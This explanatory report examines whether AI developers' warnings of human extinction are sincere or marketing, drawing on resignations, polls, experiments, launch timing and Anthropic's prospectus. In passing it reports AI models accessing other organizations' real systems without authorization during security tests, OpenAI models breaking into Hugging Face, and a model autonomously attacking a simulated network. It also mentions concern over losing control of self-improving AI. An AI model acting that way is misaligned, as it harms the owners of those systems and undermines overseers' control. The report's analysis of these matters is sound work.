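On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

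Coxon also claimed that executives tone down what they tell reporters so as to seem reasonable, but "express fear privately," according to the posts quoted by the technology blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. If he is right, executives' public warnings are milder than their real views, which is the reverse of what the advertising charge alleges.

His accusations were fairly restrained, and a person who only wanted attention would probably have alleged something worse. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it might have to.

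Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own their first shares outright, and that Coxon said he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He could have waited until November, taken the shares and then posted the same thread, so the timing of his exit is fairly good evidence that he meant what he posted.

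But he kept his equity in OpenAI. If talk of extinction raises the value of every frontier developer, he could still profit from it. Some of his words could also serve as advertising. In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), for example, he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything." Yet he also called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which few shareholders would welcome.

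Critics questioned Coxon's record. paddo cites a report that he joined Anthropic only in July, which would make his time there shorter than he said. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, says people spread lies about Coxon's employment, possibly based on a faulty AI-generated profile, and that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Skeptics also found that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. He had clearly arranged the publicity in advance, but anyone who sincerely wanted people to hear a warning would do the same.

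By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's similar farewell to OpenAI in 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the backlash against data centers, but also describes an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right or sincere.

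The replies from Coxon's former colleagues are more useful. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote the next day, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether one was on the way. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate."

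### Staff and executives

These replies are good evidence that some people who build frontier AI are afraid of it. Hubinger was writing under his own name while his employer prepared to sell shares, and a marketing department would be unlikely to approve the sentence about having no plan. His 10 percent is a personal estimate, but he can sincerely believe it even if it is inaccurate.

The replies are much weaker evidence of what staff in general believe. People who work on alignment usually chose the job because they were worried, and colleagues who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had good reason not to reply. Marcus cautions that presumably not everyone at the two companies shares the fears Coxon described.

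They reveal even less about the people in charge. Stanciuc calls Hubinger "a serving executive," but Hubinger runs a research team and doesn't decide what Anthropic sells or how it advertises. A cynical chief executive could employ hundreds of sincere researchers, and their sincerity would make the company's warnings more convincing. Coxon's claim that executives are afraid in private would bear directly on the question, but he gave no names, dates or documents. Around 2023 an anonymous employee at one of the leading companies told a journalist much the same thing, that in "very private settings" the concern was usually genuine, but neither person can be questioned further.

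Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to the top. He responded that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution," which someone could say out of fear of extinction or because of much smaller worries.

Anthropic first responded with a typical corporate statement about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." Amodei then published his essay on September 12 and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He presumably meant that it had played them down, since he was calling for a slowdown.

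Amodei's agreement with Coxon is weak evidence of sincerity. By September 13 his own head of alignment science had publicly endorsed the central claim, so a denial would have looked terrible. A sincere chief executive and an insincere one would both have agreed, so the table's two middle columns would be nearly equal. paddo goes further, saying the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing," because Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." This criticism is fair to the remark on CNN but too harsh on the essay, in which Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators into the company.

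Better evidence may have come in November, when Amodei disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If the delay was expensive and made for safety, it could be a costly signal, though only of his sincerity. It wouldn't satisfy Newport, who thinks a company with such beliefs should stop altogether.

### Records that would settle it

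Historians know what tobacco executives thought because lawsuits forced their companies to hand over internal papers. One memo, written at Brown & Williamson in 1969, included the line "Doubt is our product." A similar memo about fear, written shortly before a public warning, would be strong evidence for the charge against an AI developer.

Some records would be especially informative:

- Board papers from the weeks around May 2023 and September 2026. Directors need to know about a risk that could destroy the company along with everyone else. If executives who warned the public of extinction told their boards nothing about it, they probably didn't believe it.
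- Publicity plans and early drafts of the warnings. These would show who wanted to mention extinction, and whether anyone discussed its effect on customers or investors. They are the best evidence of intent, which a person can have alongside real fear.
- Altman's messages to colleagues in late 2023 and 2024. He might have told them that the models were proving easier to control than he had feared, or that talk of extinction was upsetting investors.

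The Musk case has revealed a lot of this kind of material about OpenAI's early years. Outsiders have seen far less of what Amodei and Hassabis wrote in private, and mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to release. Amodei concedes this problem in his September essay, where he writes of Anthropic's lengthy safety reports, in a line Ball quotes: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Litigation reduces the problem because each side looks for documents the other would rather keep private.

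An anonymous survey would be easier to arrange than a lawsuit. If an outside body asked all staff and board members at a frontier developer such as Anthropic to estimate the risk of extinction, it could find out whether Hubinger's "we" means most of the company or mostly its safety teams. But there are too few chief executives to keep their answers anonymous, so the survey would reveal more about the staff than about the people who give the warnings.

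## Whether alarm attracts customers and investors

Whether alarm sells AI depends on how potential customers and investors respond, whatever the speakers intend. The ideal study would show some of them an AI executive's warning of extinction, show others something else, and record what each group did with its money. A search of the web and research archives found no such study. The closest evidence concerns other dangers or other speakers, and it varies a good deal by audience.

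### Investors

Chief executives often boast on earnings calls, the conference calls where listed companies discuss their quarterly results, and investors learn to ignore the boasts. *A Sensemaking Model of Investor Reactions to CEO Achievement Expression* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines how investors react when a boasting executive also mentions death.

According to *Study*, the University of Colorado Boulder's summary for general readers, the researchers asked 600 people to review executives' statements that varied in how much they stressed achievement and whether they mentioned death. They also used language software to analyze thousands of transcripts of real calls from 2018 to 2022 and compared the wording with the market's response. Boasting alone had little effect, but small increases in both boasting and talk of death were associated with about 3 percent more trading and less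 negative sentiment.

Kong argues that a reminder of death makes investors anxious, and that they cope by falling back on a stereotype of the strong leader. In this account, they see the executive as confident and competent, and then find the company more attractive. If the same thing happens when Dario Amodei talks about extinction, it would provide a psychological explanation for how his warnings could work as advertising to investors.

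There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The software counted figures of speech such as "dead wrong." It also counted literal references, such as a drug company executive calling a treatment a matter of life and death, but describing a product that keeps people alive is different from telling investors that AI might kill them. The effect also seems to depend on surprise. Kong thinks mentions of death get attention because executives usually sound upbeat, but by 2026 warnings of the end of the world from AI executives were no longer surprising. The study wasn't about AI, and its transcripts stop at about the time ChatGPT came out. Finally, more trading doesn't mean a higher share price, since every trade has a seller as well as a buyer.

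Two days in September 2026 offer a rough look at prices. On September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, CNBC told its viewers about the resignation and about Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, judged that the market "barely blinked." Nvidia slipped 1.4 percent. (Phillips has owned Nvidia shares for more than 15 years, so he isn't a neutral observer.)

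The second day was September 14, when markets first opened after Amodei's call for a slowdown. AI stocks fell around the world. Nvidia lost 3.4 percent, and SoftBank, a big investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo, according to Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

Neither day looks like the result of a successful advertisement, but the second fall probably had little to do with fear of extinction, which would give investors no reason to prefer Microsoft to Nvidia. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that while chipmakers' shares fell that morning, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1 and 2 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown might benefit those three companies because they could stop building data centers and collect the returns on the ones they had, whereas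 Nvidia would lose orders.

Even the link to Amodei's call for a slowdown is uncertain. Oil was above $108 a barrel that morning, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent. Sam Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably wait until the following year to sell shares, which could by itself explain much of SoftBank's fall. Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, also coincided with a drop in technology shares. Hunter (2026), in *Market snapshot*, attributes that drop to disappointing results from the chipmaker Broadcom.

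A more basic problem with using share prices is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September, so the only prices available were those of their suppliers, backers and rivals.

In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue, given how fast AI companies had grown. But he thought the danger, if anything, counted in the companies' favor, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said of the attention Anthropic's warnings were getting, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," referring to the tour on which a company pitches its shares before listing them.

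In Singh's account, customers buy a product because they fear going without it, even if it doesn't impress them. This differs from the inference that an AI able to end civilization must also be able to do office work. Singh's mechanism makes good sense for hacking, since a bank that fears AI-assisted break-ins may well pay for an AI that finds its weak points first. It makes much less sense for extinction, which a bank can't prevent by buying a product. If Singh is right, warnings about cyberattacks are probably the ones that bring in money.

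Other investors gave Peck different answers. Paul Kedrosky said some investors think talk of doom could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. These are a few people's impressions, and investors don't always know their own reasons for buying.

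*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) is a more systematic study. It sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks, published over ten years, by type of risk, then tests whether shares sensitive to each type of news earn a different average return. Investors earned extra for holding shares exposed to news in the misinformation category. The study links this result to uncertainty about government policy, since the relevant coverage included executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments. That fits September 14, when investors seemed to care more about how people might respond to AI than about the harm it might do. The study can't show whether a chief executive's warning raises the value of the executive's own company.

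### Business buyers

The evidence on managers is better because it comes from a randomized experiment. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in Britain, for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). Each manager watched one of three videos, assigned at random and about two minutes long. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, and the other two summarized research, one on how much AI raises productivity and one on how it may displace workers. The managers then rated, on five-point scales, how strongly they intended to adopt AI, argue for it at work, and hire or lay off staff. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

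The video on job displacement cut intended adoption and advocacy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. As a hypothetical example, if managers who saw the neutral video averaged 3.8 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations would lower the average to 3.35. Merritt and colleagues also describe the effect by the share of managers who scored below the neutral group's average, which was about half of those who saw the neutral video and about two in three of those who saw the job-loss video.

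That is a large effect for a two-minute video, especially as more than 70 percent of the managers had felt positive about AI beforehand. Their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't planning to use more staff instead of AI. The video on productivity had no significant average effect, perhaps because most managers already believed that AI would make them more productive.

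This finding counts against the advertising argument. A warning that AI will take people's jobs implies that AI can do those jobs, which is what a vendor wants buyers to believe. Yet the managers who heard this warning rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, and Merritt and colleagues estimate that the two changes contributed about equally to the fall in enthusiasm.

But an executive's warning of extinction differs from this video in several ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. Job losses would fall on the manager's own team, and the manager can delay them by not adopting AI. Turning down a software subscription does nothing to prevent human extinction, so a manager who fears extinction might as well buy the software. This difference suggests that an extinction warning should put buyers off less than the video did.

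The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it. The video reported findings from researchers who weren't selling anything. A manager might dismiss a vendor's warning as a sales tactic, or might find it especially credible because vendors don't usually criticize their own products. The manager might even conclude that a vendor this worried must be careful.

The managers also stated their intentions right after watching a video, and intentions can fade long before a contract comes up for renewal. Many of them don't sign the contracts. Senior executives often push for AI because they hope to lower labor costs, so a video that alarms a team leader could appeal to the head of finance. The experiment is good evidence that fear for jobs makes middle managers less keen on AI, but it doesn't show how fear of extinction affects the people who control the budget.

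### Consumers, and what companies pay to tell them

Before most people had much experience of AI products, the label alone put shoppers off. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which people who read that a television used AI were less likely to say they would buy it than people whose description didn't mention AI. The researchers found the same effect in all eight categories of products and services they tested, and a stronger one for purchases that people already find risky, such as medical devices. Shoppers put off by a mention of AI seem unlikely to be attracted by warnings of extinction, but customers looking for the most powerful AI may react differently from people shopping for a television.

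Television advertising is expensive, so AI companies presumably fill it with whatever they expect to sell best. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The industry also presents AI to households as friendly. In the ads he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and takes care of a eulogy. His explanation is that people will only let something artificial into such personal parts of their lives if it feels authentic.

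This doesn't refute the advertising charge, because a company needn't pay for a message that news programs carry for free. It may also want different messages for different audiences. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, talk of immense and dangerous power implies that only a few companies can build AI safely, which works well for fundraising but is "a scary pitch to consumers." But consumers and investors watch the same interviews, which makes any such strategy hard to carry out. Several AI chief executives have told Axios privately that they fear a movement to ban AI, so they at least don't seem to think that frightening the public helps them.

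### What the public thinks of AI and of the warnings

In an NBC News poll published in March 2026, 26 percent of 1,000 registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent had a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran did worse (Fortune, 2026). In the same poll, 57 percent said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026).

A HarrisX poll that July found much more favorable views of AI. Barrab, in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56 percent of 2,011 voters viewed it favorably and 36 percent unfavorably. Part of the gap may come from the answer options the pollsters offered, since 28 percent of voters in NBC's poll took neither side, compared with only 8 percent in HarrisX's. But that can't explain the whole gap, because adding all of NBC's uncommitted voters to the 26 percent who viewed AI favorably would bring the total to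 only 54 percent. Any argument that the warnings have ruined AI's reputation should therefore account for both polls.

Neither figure measures sales. A Brookings survey cited by Fortune found that about 56 percent of Americans use AI tools, so many people must be using tools they don't much like. Fear of extinction may affect people's software subscriptions as little as it seems to affect their politics. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a poll of 3,008 voters from the early summer of 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues.

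Two experiments show that people change their beliefs when they hear the case that AI could cause human extinction, but neither asked anyone to buy anything. In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiment, headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found bigger shifts among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how the general public would respond.

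Public First also asked Americans whether they think the warnings are sincere, in a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, just after Amodei's essay came out. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted to pause development, while 31 percent wanted to continue it.

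Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying." That could be bad for business, because the advertising argument holds only if the audience accepts that AI is powerful but dismisses the danger, and most Americans in this poll took the danger seriously. However, the poll presented sincere belief and marketing as alternatives, so a respondent who thinks that Amodei is truly frightened and that his fear also sells Claude had no obvious answer to give.

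People can also think someone is sincere without trusting them. Later in September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That is a problem for any developer that hopes its warnings will make it look like the responsible choice. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), from May, Elon Musk's warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk, and several mentioned, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

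It is hard to say how much of the public's unease comes from the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure that had barely changed since March despite the publicity Coxon and Amodei received in between. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent held the view in its title that October. One of them was a truck driver from Minnesota whose chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

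### Why rising investment doesn't settle the matter

Investment in AI has grown enormously in the same years that its developers have become more alarmed. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while Amodei was warning about the technology, and Fortune put big technology companies' spending on AI at up to $700 billion. This timing does not by itself show that the alarm helped to raise the money.

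Better models may have produced both the warnings and the investment, a possibility that Swoboda and colleagues raised in the case of ChatGPT. Suppose that each new generation of models leads investors to put in another $50 billion and executives to issue ten more warnings. After four generations there have been 40 warnings and $200 billion of investment, and a graph of one against the other is a straight line. Yet the investors would have put in the same amount if every executive had kept quiet. Investment can also cause alarm, because it pays for the computing power that makes models more capable and therefore more frightening.

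Amazon and Meta have spent heavily on AI even though their chief executives, Andy Jassy and Mark Zuckerberg, play down the idea of extinction, so a company can justify such spending without warning of extinction. But there are too few frontier developers, and they differ in too many other ways, for a comparison to isolate the effect of what their leaders say.

An experiment could test whether alarm attracts customers. Researchers would need a real AI company that few people have heard of, so that participants could buy its product but would have no settled opinion of the company. They would recruit people who choose software for businesses and randomly assign them to four groups.

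| Group | What participants read about the company's AI |
|---|---|
| A | A plain description of the product |
| B | The same description, plus the chief executive's claim that the company's AI will soon outperform human experts |
| C | Everything group B reads, plus the chief executive's warning that such AI could cause human extinction |
| D | Everything group B reads, plus the same warning from a scientist with nothing to sell |

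Each participant would then divide a real budget between this product and its competitors, and their employer would keep whatever they bought. The researchers could repeat the exercise with professional investors bidding their own money for small stakes in the company.

The comparison between groups B and C matters most. If warnings work as advertising, group C should spend more than group B. If both groups spend more than group A but about the same as each other, the boast increases spending and the warning adds nothing. Comparing C with D would show whether it matters that the warning comes from the vendor.

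The experiment would have to be large, because even a small effect would be valuable on billions of dollars of sales. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of finding one when there is none. An effect as big as the one in the managers' experiment, around 0.45, would need only about 80 people per group. An effect of 0.1 would need nearly 1,600 per group, or more than 6,000 in all.

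Few universities could recruit 6,000 corporate software buyers, but a frontier developer could cheaply run a similar experiment by sending prospective customers different sales emails at random. Companies often test their marketing this way. If an AI developer has ever tested a warning of extinction against a plainer pitch, its records would be evidence of what the company intended as well as what worked.

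By late 2026 most Americans had already heard that AI might destroy humanity, so an experiment could measure only the effect of hearing it again. A finding of no effect might mean that such warnings never worked as marketing, or that they had already had their full effect.

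## Whether warnings follow launches, funding rounds and share sales

Without an experiment, critics often argue from timing, saying that AI developers tend to issue warnings when they have a model to launch or money to raise. Their examples include OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model off general sale in April 2026, and the report on self-improving AI that Anthropic published in June 2026, the month it first filed to go public.

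### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It was worried about fake news stories, impersonation and automated spam, not extinction. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5.

After the warning, OpenAI created a for-profit arm on March 11 that could take outside investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But GPT-2 wasn't for sale, and OpenAI had no commercial product until June 2020, so the warning can hardly have been aimed at customers. It could still have impressed investors or recruits.

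The danger from GPT-2 proved small. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72, so withholding the full model protected people from very little. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also already built and released their own copy. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

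That kind of misuse did occur once models improved. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that were using its AI. So OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about where language models were heading. It had also called the staged release an experiment, a more modest claim than the one in headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

### Mythos, April 2026

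On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their code before other developers had comparable models.

Outsiders could check this danger without waiting for a disaster. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had Mythos attack a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded bank, but Anthropic had clearly not made up the ability.

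The restriction gained less time than one might have hoped. Later that month, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale with safeguards, finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. A skeptic could conclude that Anthropic had dramatized what its competitor treated as an ordinary launch, but could equally conclude that OpenAI should have been more careful, especially since its models broke into Hugging Face that July.

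Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos, which looks like a costly signal of sincerity. But the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because a company short of computing power loses less by turning customers away. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged underestimating how much computing power it would need.

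### The June report and the draft prospectus

The dates fit the critics' account best in the third case. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *When AI builds itself* appeared the same month. It warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and included impressive figures on Claude's coding.

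The report can't have helped raise the $65 billion, because investors had already committed it. It could have helped with the later share sale, as Cal Newport suspected, but securities law made that risky. A company may not offer shares to ordinary investors until it files its prospectus publicly, and the SEC counts publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. Anthropic's June 1 announcement accordingly contains little beyond the submission itself. In 2004 Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because of concerns that the interview had broken these rules.

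A company may continue its ordinary publishing during this period. Anthropic had long published research on AI risk, so its lawyers could reasonably have approved the report. The law makes a deliberate advertisement to investors less likely but doesn't rule one out.

It is harder to check whether the danger in the report is real than it was for Mythos, because no outside body has tested whether Claude can build its own successor. Anthropic itself became more definite. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended its prospectus on November 2 to say that "we may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The prospectus lists this among the risks, but an investor could easily read it as good news.

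### How to test the timing

A few warnings issued near a launch or funding round prove little without an estimate of how many would fall there by chance. Frontier developers launch models and raise money so often that a warning issued on a random day has a good chance of falling near one or the other.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has seven launches or funding rounds a year, and a week counts as "near" one if it is the same week, the week before or the week after. If none of these periods overlap, 21 of the year's 52 weeks are near an event, or about 40 percent. Now suppose the company's executives give eight warnings at times that have nothing to do with its business. On average 3.2 of the eight will fall near an event. The chance that at least five do is

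P(5 or more) = Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(8−*k*), for *k* = 5 to 8

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the eight warnings. The four terms are 0.124, 0.041, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.17. A critic who found five matches out of eight would therefore have found something that happens 17 percent of the time by luck.

The result depends heavily on how crowded the calendar is.

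| Share of weeks near an event | At least 5 of 8 match by luck | At least 6 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 17% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 59% | 32% | 11% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for Anthropic in 2026. The company raised money in February and May, submitted a draft prospectus in June, filed publicly in October and sold shares in November. It also released several models during the year. The problem gets worse if a critic also counts other companies' events. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were all moving toward share sales. A critic who counts events at any of the three will find few weeks that summer without one nearby.

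The width of the window matters just as much. OpenAI created its for-profit arm 25 days after it announced GPT-2. That gap is too long to count under the rule above, but it would count if a critic allowed a month on either side. Anthropic announced Mythos roughly two months after one funding round and seven weeks before the next, so the window must be about seven weeks wide to link the announcement to either round. Anyone running the test has to choose the window before looking at the dates.

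Critics also have to count all the warnings. Suppose executives give 20 warnings in the illustration and eight of them, exactly the expected 40 percent, fall near a launch or funding round. A critic will notice those eight because a warning followed by a funding round makes a better story than one followed by nothing. If an article lists only those eight, every warning in it will fall near a launch or funding round, but only because of how the critic chose them. Defenders can make the same mistake by listing only warnings from quiet months. A fair count would also include launches that came with no warning.

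Warnings also come in clusters. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation led within days to statements by Evan Hubinger, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and counting the resignation and the three statements as four independent warnings would exaggerate the evidence. If the eight warnings in the illustration were really two clusters of four, all eight would land near an event 16 percent of the time, against less than 0.1 percent if they were independent. One way to correct for this is to keep the gaps between warnings fixed, shift all the dates by the same random number of weeks, and count the matches again. Repeating this a thousand times lets a researcher see whether the real dates match unusually well.

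### When a launch is the reason for the warning

Even a very strong match in timing wouldn't show that a warning was meant as marketing. A developer learns what a new model can do by testing it, usually just before release, and an honest developer would report anything alarming then. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have warned people about Mythos before the model existed. Warnings about a particular model will therefore almost always coincide with its launch, whatever the developer's motive.

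Funding rounds and share sales are more informative than launches, since raising money doesn't reveal any new danger. If warnings cluster around funding rounds even when there is no new model, that supports the charge that they are advertising. The comparison is imperfect because a strong model often leads to a funding round a few weeks later.

Comparing developers' warnings with those of people who don't sell AI would also help. If Yoshua Bengio's warnings cluster around the same launches as Amodei's, the new models probably explain the timing of both. But if only Amodei's cluster around Anthropic's funding rounds, that timing needs another explanation.

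A match in dates also suggests marketing only if the company chose when to issue the warning. In May 2023 Anthropic announced a $450 million funding round exactly a week before its leaders' names appeared on the extinction statement. That is a match on a simple count, but the Center for AI Safety organized and released the statement. Amodei did choose when to publish his essay of September 12, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's public filing, but Coxon had resigned four days earlier and reporters were already asking what Amodei thought.

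No one seems to have published a count that meets these conditions. The three cases are real, and the June report did come suspiciously close to a share sale, but three cases chosen because they fit can't establish a pattern. The test would also miss a company that always wanted to look powerful, because it would warn all year round and the timing of its warnings would show no pattern.

### Extinction in a prospectus

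Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. It is a different kind of evidence because it is meant to sell shares, and the people who sign it can be sued if it misleads buyers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and directs readers to the risks that begin on page 26.

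*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the sentence from the filing that drew most of the headlines. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised," inside the company and by outside researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

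Mills reports that Axios counted 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers. Quantinuum is a better guide to current practice, because Meta went public, as Facebook, in 2012. Anthropic's section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's but less than 40 percent longer than Quantinuum's, even though nobody expects quantum computers to end civilization. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. So the section's length is mostly a matter of convention. Its mention of extinction is unusual, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes.

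### Why the law rewards bad news

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which companies had to tell investors what risks they faced. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

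Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders eventually sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $50 because of a danger the company had left out, buyers would lose $33 a share, or about $32 billion. Adding a sentence about the danger costs almost nothing. Judges are also more likely to dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if the company printed specific warnings beside it. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to include a remote danger than to leave it out.

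Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, but the same sentence also covers catastrophes that people would survive. By October it would have been reckless to omit the subject, because Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent, and a disappointed shareholder could have shown his post to a jury. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and included an attempt at drafting the passage. Anthropic's frequent talk of danger had itself become a legal risk. Chakravorti quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that it expects political trouble over them too.

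According to The State of AI, existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, until the company had to put its beliefs into a document with legal force. This is a good reason to read the prospectus closely. But legal force applies to the exact wording, and Anthropic says only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns. That is plainly true, and would be even if Amodei thought the concerns were nonsense. A sentence such as "our chief executive believes there is at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" would have told readers much more about his beliefs.

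The law may also explain Anthropic's unusual candor about its own models. Courts have dealt harshly with companies that describe a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." According to Mills, it also disclosed that four models had accessed other organizations' real systems without authorization during security tests.

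### Does the filing play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI news, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot." He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice," and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly prosaic. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

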